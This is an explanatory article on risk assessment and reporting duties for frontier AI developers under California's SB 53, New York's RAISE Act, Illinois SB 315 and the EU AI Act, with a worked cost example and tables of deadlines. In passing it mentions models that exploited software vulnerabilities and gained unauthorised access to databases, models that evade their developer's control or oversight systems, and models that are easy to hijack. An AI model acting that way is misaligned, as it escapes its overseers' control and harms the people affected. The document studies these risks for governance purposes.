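# Risk assessments as a tool for government oversight of frontier AI companies

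## What a risk assessment duty is and why governments want one

A risk assessment duty, in AI law, requires a company that builds one of the most capable AI models to assess and report the severe harms the model could cause, such as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or the loss of human control over the system. California and the European Union both impose versions of the duty. Supporters see it as a way to keep officials informed without slowing the industry, since the company files its report and continues without waiting for permission. Critics reply that a company that sets its own tests and judges the results will tend to pass.

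The duty applies to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed proposal for regulating such models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety. The definition includes "could" because developers are meant to test a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. But a company has no simple way to tell whether its model "could" be dangerous, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. Lawmakers have instead relied on the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model, which a company can count. The usual threshold in American law is 10^26 operations.

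The threshold is an imperfect proxy for risk. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it in 2025, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

### What the developer knows and officials do not

Any civil servant can open an account and question a released model, but only with its refusals and filters in place. The developer can test the model without those safeguards, test copies saved partway through training, and see results it chose not to publish. It also has models it has not released. Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies often use new models internally, and try them on paid testers, before any wide launch. Some models may never go on sale, because the company would rather use them to develop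 its own products. Someone could steal such a model before outsiders knew it existed. Near misses are even harder for outsiders to see. If someone tries and fails to steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), the company's security staff may be the only people who know.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert study requested by the state's governor, concluded that developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. It drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 large developers on how much they publish. The average score was 47% on risks, 31% on measures against those risks, and 15% on what happens once the models are in use. Independent researchers cannot easily obtain the missing information themselves, because many companies' terms of service prohibit the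 kind of testing that safety research needs. A researcher who finds a flaw therefore risks being banned.

But the developer's own knowledge of its model is incomplete. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its performance significantly, and years after OpenAI launched GPT-3, one user found a nonsense string that made it malfunction. A company's assessment therefore gives officials the company's own incomplete view of the model.

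### From a question about pathogens to a release decision

A risk assessment is a documented judgement of what severe harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are adequate. To judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, assessors first have to settle who that "someone" is and how much help counts, since even a biology textbook helps a little. For example, in early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

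Staff and outside experts then test the model by setting it problems in biology and trying to draw out dangerous abilities. Striking results can still be hard to interpret. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but they caution that exams written for people may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the settings where people use it.

Assessors also need a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk compared with what a person could do without it. If a search engine already supplies the same help, the model adds little. Assessors separately test control, meaning whether the model reliably refuses harmful requests and whether a determined user can trick it into complying. They consider defences outside the company too, because the same model poses less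 risk where firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

After the risk assessment, someone has to decide about release. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible outcomes and illustrated each with a system that has some knowledge of biology.

| Judgement reached | Example system | Proposed decision |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions and some high-school ones | Release with no extra restrictions |
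| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person, without producing new insights | Release, but restrict transfer of the weights to high-risk parties and monitor closely, for perhaps 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps generate vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release behind strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on modifying the model |
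| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

Risk assessments do not always give a clear result. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the company's threshold for them, because it could not rule that out. Assessments also become outdated, because new tools and prompting techniques can make a model more capable after its release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested repeating a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months.

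### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law could require several things of the developer in the pathogen example. It could require the developer to assess the model by running the tests and writing down a conclusion. It could require the developer to disclose that conclusion to an agency or to the public. It could set a standard, so that any model above a certain level of risk must have particular safeguards, whatever the company thinks of them. Or it could require approval, so that the developer can't release the model until an official agrees.

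Older industries offer familiar comparisons. US securities law requires companies to disclose financial information regularly, and investors draw their own conclusions. California's building code sets a standard by limiting the rise of a household step to 7.5 inches. Drug companies cannot sell a medicine until it has been properly tested and approved.

Governments usually require assessment and disclosure together, but they can require disclosure alone. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report the results of safety tests to the federal government. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the requirement covered only tests that the company had conducted, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire. Under a literal reading, a developer that had run no such test had no result to report. Such a rule gives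 a company that is worried about what a test might find a reason not to run it.

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, each large developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it, so the company sets the standard it is held to.

A risk assessment duty, strictly defined, requires companies to assess risks and disclose their findings. Requiring companies to meet external standards or obtain approval is a stronger measure. Supporters claim that the duty does not affect the industry's pace, which depends especially on there being no approval step.

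### What officials hope to gain

The most immediate benefit to governments is advance warning of dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold. Google likewise reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Such statements give officials some time to prepare, for instance by pressing DNA suppliers to tighten their screening. No California law compelled either company to publish these findings, so a duty would matter most for developers that would otherwise withhold theirs, and for models not yet released to the public.

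Officials also want better evidence for writing later rules. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review involving 30 countries. Governments that act early may impose useless measures, while those that wait for firm proof may act too late. Reports from developers are supposed to improve the evidence in the meantime. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a law of this type that gathers information for future oversight and avoids directly constraining model development.

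A filed assessment is also a record, and the history of tobacco shows why a government might want one. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the health effects of smoking, while research they funded privately reinforced the link with disease. Much of what the companies knew came out through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. If the law had required the manufacturers to file their findings, officials could have compared them with the public statements decades earlier. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also conclude from the case that a company can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, which is why they want independent checks alongside disclosure.

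The duty may change what a company does before it files anything. A developer that must answer the pathogen question in writing has to assign someone to it, and will find it harder to claim later that nobody had thought of the problem. This argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of transparency are "often difficult to measure".

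### From a 2023 proposal to SB 53

Anderljung's co-authors on the 2023 proposal worked at universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper included a notice that authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim. They proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, "visibility" for regulators through reporting and similar means, and a way to enforce the standards. Risk assessment before release was among the first standards they suggested. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough and considered government licences, but only for the riskiest activities. They also worried that premature rules would reflect a poor understanding of the technology and then be hard to change.

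Governments first wanted to see what AI developers were doing. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to report test results, their training activities and how they protected their model weights. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Because the federal reporting duty rested on a presidential order, President Trump could revoke it by signing another, which he did on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

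California had by then tried legislation. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have made developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut their models down (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). It would also have exposed them to liability for harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The blogger thezvi saw it as less burdensome, describing most of its required safeguards in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as an obligation to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

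Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked three scholars to lead the expert study that became the California report. Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025. They took no position on any bill, and recommended a "trust but verify" approach that relies on what developers know about their own models and lets outsiders check it.

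Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Singer, who had been a lead writer of the California report, and Phillips-Robins describe the new law as a lighter touch than SB 1047, which had drawn criticism for its liability, shutdown and cloud-computing provisions. SB 53 did not really answer the objection in the veto message. It still selects models by training computation, and it confines most of its requirements to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although a state agency must report each year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating. It differed from SB 1047 in requiring less of the companies it covered. Legislators also weakened the "verify" part of "trust but verify" by removing a requirement for outside audits before the final vote, though they kept whistleblower protections.

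At the federal level, by contrast, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine new models before wider release to trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary, which leaves a gap in coverage if a major developer declines.

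## The argument that officials can be informed without slowing industry

The supporters' argument for a risk assessment duty rests on six premises:

1. Developers know things about their models that officials do not.
2. A duty to assess and report passes that knowledge to officials.
3. Officials can do something useful with it.
4. Compliance is cheap for the companies the law covers.
5. The duty does not delay a release, because the company needs nobody's approval.
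6. Commercial secrets stay protected.

Some of these points are claims of fact, and others are design choices. One factual claim is that developers know more than officials, and the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found in companies' public disclosures suggest that they do. The cost of compliance is also a factual matter, though legislators influence it when they decide which companies to cover. The design choices are to require no approval and to let companies black out trade secrets in published documents.

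The argument assumes that assessments will pass knowledge to officials and that officials can use it. Both premises depend only partly on how the law is written. Legislators decide what a developer must report and what an agency may do in response, but they cannot guarantee that testers will draw out a model's abilities or that the agency will have staff who understand the results. Supporters can answer objections to a law's design by amending it, but only better testing will answer the objection that assessments miss dangerous abilities.

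The premises can also conflict, because a company that is allowed to withhold whatever it calls a trade secret will tell officials less. Legislators can ease this by letting the company redact the public version of its risk assessment while officials receive the full one.

### "Trust but verify" and the evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and too late, is acute for AI because experts read the same evidence so differently. Bommasani and colleagues note that some experts think large-scale harms, such as AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control, are decades away, while others expect them within months.

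Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments need not wait until someone has been harmed, because sound policy can also rest on prediction. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Because predictions about AI are much less certain, they recommend policies that generate evidence, including public reporting by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms after release. A government can adopt these early at fairly low risk, because a reporting rule that proves useless is easier to undo than a licensing agency.

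Bommasani and colleagues favor a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers supply the evidence and others check it because developers have a stake in the result. They draw this lesson partly from the energy industry, where companies documented the risks of climate change internally but misrepresented critical data in public.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to SB 53. They describe the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. They also point out that some risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Officials now have real incidents to learn from, at least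 for cyberattacks.

The Carnegie report does not independently confirm the California one, because the two share leading contributors. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California study, belonged to the Carnegie writing group. Since finishing their work on the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. These connections do not show that the argument is wrong.

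### Other supporters and their interests

Support also comes from people who usually distrust regulation. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours free markets, and in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from the same difficulty, which scholars call the pacing problem, but make the more dramatic argument that if governments accept that AI could soon transform society, almost anything that improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. The *Radical Optionality* website lists reporting requirements among the steps governments can take now "without creating significant barriers to innovation". According to the website, officials will gain practice in collecting and analysing sensitive information, which is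 a benefit even if the early reports contain little of interest. Readers who doubt that transformative AI is near will find the general argument less persuasive, but a light reporting duty might still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that sharing risk assessments with a government should add little work, because frontier training runs are long and expensive and companies already assess their risks while planning them. A threshold based on training computation also limits the duty to the few companies that can afford such runs. Belfield assumed that each company would carry out only one or two a year, so the burden would grow if companies trained models more often. His argument is also weaker for developers whose existing assessments are poor, since they would have to do new work, though a supporter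 might reply that the law should burden those developers.

Governments do not yet agree on which companies to cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and other international approaches. It finds that they broadly agree on the outlines of frontier AI regulation but still differ on definitions and scope. A claim that compliance is cheap "for the companies covered" may therefore hold under some laws but not others.

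OpenAI, which has the most obvious stake in the argument, proposed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that federal law require developers to evaluate severe risks, explain why any residual risk is acceptable, and publish reports with trade secrets removed. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, would later evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

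So OpenAI accepts some delay. Its proposal has no approval step, but a developer would still have to wait until CAISI finished or the deadline passed. How much this slowed the industry would depend on the deadline, which the proposal does not specify.

OpenAI would also benefit from another part of its plan, under which Congress would override state laws on the same risks and leave the company with a single set of rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of the proposal, notes that OpenAI published it a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Still, the proposal is stricter than a company seeking the lightest possible rules would want. It includes yearly independent audits and enforceable penalties, and it opposes blanket protection from liability.

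Other supporters of a middle course worry more about the alternatives. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of frontier AI are too varied for one licensing body to handle, and that such a body would be vulnerable to political pressure from the industry and its opponents. But he thinks leaving companies alone is unlikely to work either, citing Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. He wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying companies' safety claims.

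### Getting companies to reveal what they know

Supporters often cite securities law as proof that disclosure can work, even though a legal duty to report does not ensure that a company reports everything it knows. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* notes that after the 1929 crash Congress required companies to disclose material risks in annual, quarterly and event-driven reports. The article, whose authors run a project promoting AI disclosure, argues that such reports turn private knowledge into facts that outsiders can verify, which helps auditors, banks and journalists do their work.

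The analogy with financial auditing is useful but incomplete. An auditor can compare reported revenue with bank records. It is much harder to check a developer's claim that its model would give little help to someone making a pathogen, because the evidence is the developer's own tests and its judgement of what they mean.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer supports the premise that developers know more than officials. He writes that a regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that a company that knows this will act strategically. He also criticises existing AI regulation as "vast, fragmented and largely incoherent", and includes New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, among his examples. Fryer has business interests in the area, as he is an entrepreneur and works with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because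 of the legal risk.

One remedy from economics is to offer companies a choice of rules and learn from their choices. Suppose a developer could either open its records to a certified auditor in return for lighter compliance requirements, or avoid the auditor and accept liability for all the harm its models cause. A developer that knew its models were safe would choose the auditor, who would find nothing alarming. A developer hiding a problem would expect the auditor to find it and might prefer liability. If it chose liability, officials would have reason to suspect a problem that the developer would never have reported.

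This scheme depends on developers knowing how dangerous their own models are, but their knowledge is incomplete. The threat of liability is also weaker for a catastrophe so large that the company could not pay the damages.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) use a mathematical model to reach a different solution. They assume that developers disagree about the risks and that the regulator cannot see what each developer believes. Under these assumptions, a tax on expected harm does not produce the best result. Under their preferred policy, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a period of experimentation, such as a limited trial with selected users. It then uses the results to decide whether to allow public release or withdraw the algorithm. In their model, information is valuable because the regulator can still change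 the outcome.

### What a report is worth: an example

Some opponents of early regulation also stress the value of information. The International Center for Law & Economics, for example, argues for "strategic forbearance", meaning that regulators should hold back while they learn more. Supporters of a reporting duty can accept this and add that officials will learn little by waiting if companies keep the relevant facts to themselves.

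A simple calculation shows how much a report could help. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and officials do nothing, society suffers 100 units of harm. Officials can prevent all of that harm with a strict rule, such as a ban on release until the developer adds stronger safeguards. The rule itself does 15 units of harm through delay and lost benefits, whether or not the model is dangerous.

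A report can change what officials decide. Without one, they should do nothing, since the rule costs 15 and the expected loss from inaction is 10.

| What officials have | What they do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Nothing | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| A perfect report | Apply the rule only if the model is dangerous | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |
| A report that misses half of dangerous cases | Apply the rule only if the report reveals danger | (0.05 × 15) + (0.05 × 100) = 5.75 |
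| A report in which the developer always writes "safe" | Nothing | 10 |
| A perfect report but no power to act | Nothing | 10 |

The perfect report is worth 8.5 units, the difference between 10 and 1.5. The report that misses half of the dangerous cases is still worth 4.25. If writing and reading such a report cost more than 4.25 units, society would be better off without the duty to produce it.

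The numbers are invented. The example assumes that officials know the probabilities and costs, and that they treat a unit lost by industry as equal to a unit lost by the public. It also assumes that the rule works perfectly, that officials can apply it before any harm occurs, and that the report costs nothing, causes no delay, and never describes a safe model as dangerous. If developers missed half of the dangerous cases and also raised false alarms about a tenth of safe models, the expected loss would rise from 5.75 to 7.1.

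The calculation also leaves out any effect on the developer's conduct. If preparing the report led the developer to fix a problem, the reporting duty could do some good even when officials had no power to act.

### Reports that lead to delays

All of the benefit in the example comes from cases in which officials read the report and impose a costly rule, which delays the model's release. The premise that the duty does not delay release is therefore true only in the sense that reporting causes no delay by itself, since officials may cause one after reading the report. Supporters can still argue that this is better for industry than a licensing system, in which safe models wait too.

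A reporting law also does not prevent the government from using other powers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well. According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the Anthropic order at first applied only to non-Americans, but the company concluded it could comply only by blocking everyone. The department lifted the ban on June 30, after Anthropic changed the model's safety protections.

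Both restrictions ended within weeks. They show that a developer can meet a reporting duty that requires no approval and still face a sudden halt, though they did not result from a failure of the state reporting laws. The Economist complained that officials seemed to be inventing the rules as they went. Better information might make such interventions more predictable or give officials more reasons to intervene.

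The duty could also become stricter over time. Belfield suggested that advance notice of a training run might develop into a required risk assessment, and later into approval by a regulator. He saw this as a reasonable response to growing risks, but the prospect might lead a company to resist the notice requirement. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require evaluations before deployment or ways to shut down dangerous systems. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that none had become law by late November 2026.

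### Better than nothing, or enough?

People who defend reporting duties may mean only that officials are better off with the reports than without them, or they may be making the stronger claim that the reports give officials enough to oversee the industry.

Even the weak claim has exceptions. In the example, a false assurance of safety does no damage because officials would have done nothing anyway. If the chance of danger were 20%, however, the expected loss from inaction would be 20, so without a report officials would choose the strict rule and lose 15. If a developer then wrote "safe" regardless of the facts, and officials believed it, they would drop the rule and the expected loss would rise to 20, making the report worse than no report.

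An accurate report would help industry in the same situation. Officials who would otherwise restrict every model could restrict only the dangerous ones, and the expected loss would fall from 15 to 3. A developer with safe models therefore has a reason to want credible reports, especially when officials are already worried.

The strong claim is much harder to defend, and the duty's best-known supporters mostly avoid it. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last word on governing advanced AI. The American Enterprise Institute report describes transparency as a starting point, and OpenAI wants Congress to build beyond the state laws. Bommasani and colleagues also never proposed disclosure on its own.

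Whether reports are "enough" depends partly on how much risk the public will accept. In the original example, if *m* is the share of dangerous cases that the reports miss, the expected loss is 1.5 + 8.5*m*. To bring the loss down to 3, developers could miss at most about 18% of dangerous cases. Officials would have trouble confirming that developers met this limit, because counting the cases a developer's tests missed would require a better test.

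## What must be reported, when, and to whom

California, New York and Illinois have written their reporting duties in nearly identical language, while the European Union has built a different system around its regulator. California's rules, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), have applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, takes effect the same day, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

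New York's RAISE Act came to resemble California's law late in the process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026. The replacement adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

### Which companies and models the laws cover

In all three states, a frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a guide in the National Law Review, the laws do not normally cover a business that only buys an AI application. The New York law can cover a company based elsewhere,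 because it applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

The revenue test matters because smaller frontier developers have to publish almost nothing about risk. When they release a model, they must post their web address, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. A company funded by investors, with no sales, could train a model far above the threshold and have to publish only those seven items. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In its findings, the California Legislature accepted that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

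The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that line. The tenfold difference between the thresholds could affect companies such as France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used California's threshold to decide which places host a frontier developer. It found that neither company had trained a model above that threshold, based on published estimates.

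The laws also differ in the harms they cover. The states' definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. If a model helped criminals commit 20,000 unconnected frauds costing $100,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The definition also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from another source, which writes into law the comparison with a search engine that assessors already make.

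Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks. Three roughly match the American list, and the fourth is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
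|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2025 |
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Companies that must report on risk | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Any provider of a covered model |
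| Registration | None | Company files a disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Company files a disclosure statement, renewed yearly | Company notifies the Commission of each model within two weeks |
| Report at release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report with machine-readable summaries | Model Report to the AI Office |
| Report on internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary to the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on a schedule it agrees to | Summary to the Emergency Management Agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No separate report |
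| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |

### The public report at release

Large frontier developers in the three states must first publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, use outside evaluators and decide whether to release a model. They must review it at least once a year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The New York law requires a little more than California's, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

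The transparency report describes how the developer applied its framework to a particular model. Besides the seven basic items, a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. None of the laws prescribes how long or detailed the summaries must be.

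The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model, so officials aren't guaranteed time to read it before customers gain access. The developer also doesn't have to send the report to state officials, who can read it on the company's website like everyone else.

Deployment means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can let outsiders test a model without publishing anything. A launch to a few trusted customers would count, unless its main purpose was testing.

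A developer must also issue a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The laws leave it to the developer to explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This avoids a new report for every minor update, but it also gives the developer some control over when the duty applies. A developer that set a high threshold could make a model much more capable through a series of updates without issuing a new report.

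Illinois's transparency report has no start date of its own and seems to be due from 2027, but developers do not need a framework until January 1, 2028. The report must summarise risk assessments conducted under that framework, so some developers may have none to summarise in the first year. This gap may not matter much in practice, because a large developer covered by California's law will already have a framework.

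### The confidential summary of internal use

The transparency report covers models that a company releases. The states also require a large developer to send a state agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Internal use might mean having a model write the company's software, run its experiments or help train the next model. The framework must also describe how the company manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

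In California, these summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal that accepts both internal-use summaries and incident reports confidentially. New York's summaries go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, they go to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

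The states differ in how much control the company has over the timetable. A developer in California may replace the three-month cycle with "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing. The law does not define "reasonable", so a company might propose filing once a year and leave the state to object. In New York, the office has to agree to any alternative. The Illinois law also mentions its agency's agreement, but the sentence is clumsily worded, and it is unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to later updates.

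New York's regulator has already turned the three-month rule into fixed deadlines. Its current guidance, as the National Law Review reports it, requires each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. For 2027, the deadlines are:

| Period | Summary due |
|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | April 30, 2027 |
| April to June 2027 | July 30, 2027 |
| July to September 2027 | October 30, 2027 |
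| October to December 2027 | January 30, 2028 |

A company that finished an assessment in the first week of January could therefore wait until the end of April, nearly four months, before telling the regulator. That delay is probably acceptable for a model whose abilities change slowly, but it is long if the assessment found something alarming. The laws require a faster report only if the problem also meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

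An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required companies to publicly disclose their assessments of models they use internally. The enacted version instead requires them to send confidential summaries to Cal OES and exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The legislature explained the exemption by finding that such assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

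This reasoning has some force, because a detailed account of how an unreleased model finds software vulnerabilities could help criminals, or help a thief choose which company to target. Developers may also be more candid in a document that their competitors can't read. But the change also means that academics, journalists and rival laboratories, who might have spotted a weak assessment, can no longer read it. The company sends officials only a summary of its assessment, so the change did not give them a fuller document.

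The summaries may not reach much of the government either. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but that provision does not cover internal-use summaries. Illinois's law has the same omission. The New York State Senate text, by contrast, lets DIGIT share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. If an assessment suggested that a model could help design a pathogen, DIGIT would have clear authority to send the summary to federal biosecurity officials, while Cal OES would need authority from another provision or law.

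### How the EU's Model Report differs

In the EU, a company that has signed the code of practice must give its main document, the Model Report, to the AI Office by the time it places a model on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the company is acting in good faith and needs more time, it can send an interim report first and the full one within 15 business days.

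The Model Report that a company submits to the AI Office contains a description of the model, an analysis of each risk, the safeguards applied, and the company's reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes reports from outside evaluators where these exist. A state transparency report can consist of summaries that don't explain why the company thought the model was safe enough to release, although companies voluntarily include this explanation in many system cards.

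In the EU, officials receive the full report, and the company publishes a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In the American states, officials receive the same version as the public, with any trade secrets blacked out. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years, but it has no automatic duty to send it to anyone.

The company must also update its Model Report if something undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, for example if users discover a way around an important safeguard. It must normally send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The state laws do not require a new transparency report when the developer learns something new about an unchanged model.

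The code is voluntary. A company that does not sign it must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but has to show the Commission in some other way that it is doing so. The code's specific requirements for the Model Report's contents and deadlines bind only signatories.

### Reports of incidents

Incident reports supplement the predictions in risk assessments with information about what has gone wrong. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test, so a company cannot delay reporting in New York or Illinois by leaving its investigation unfinished. Illinois requires reports to both the attorney general and the emergency agency. If an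 incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under these provisions. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the duty to report it arises only after the harm has occurred.

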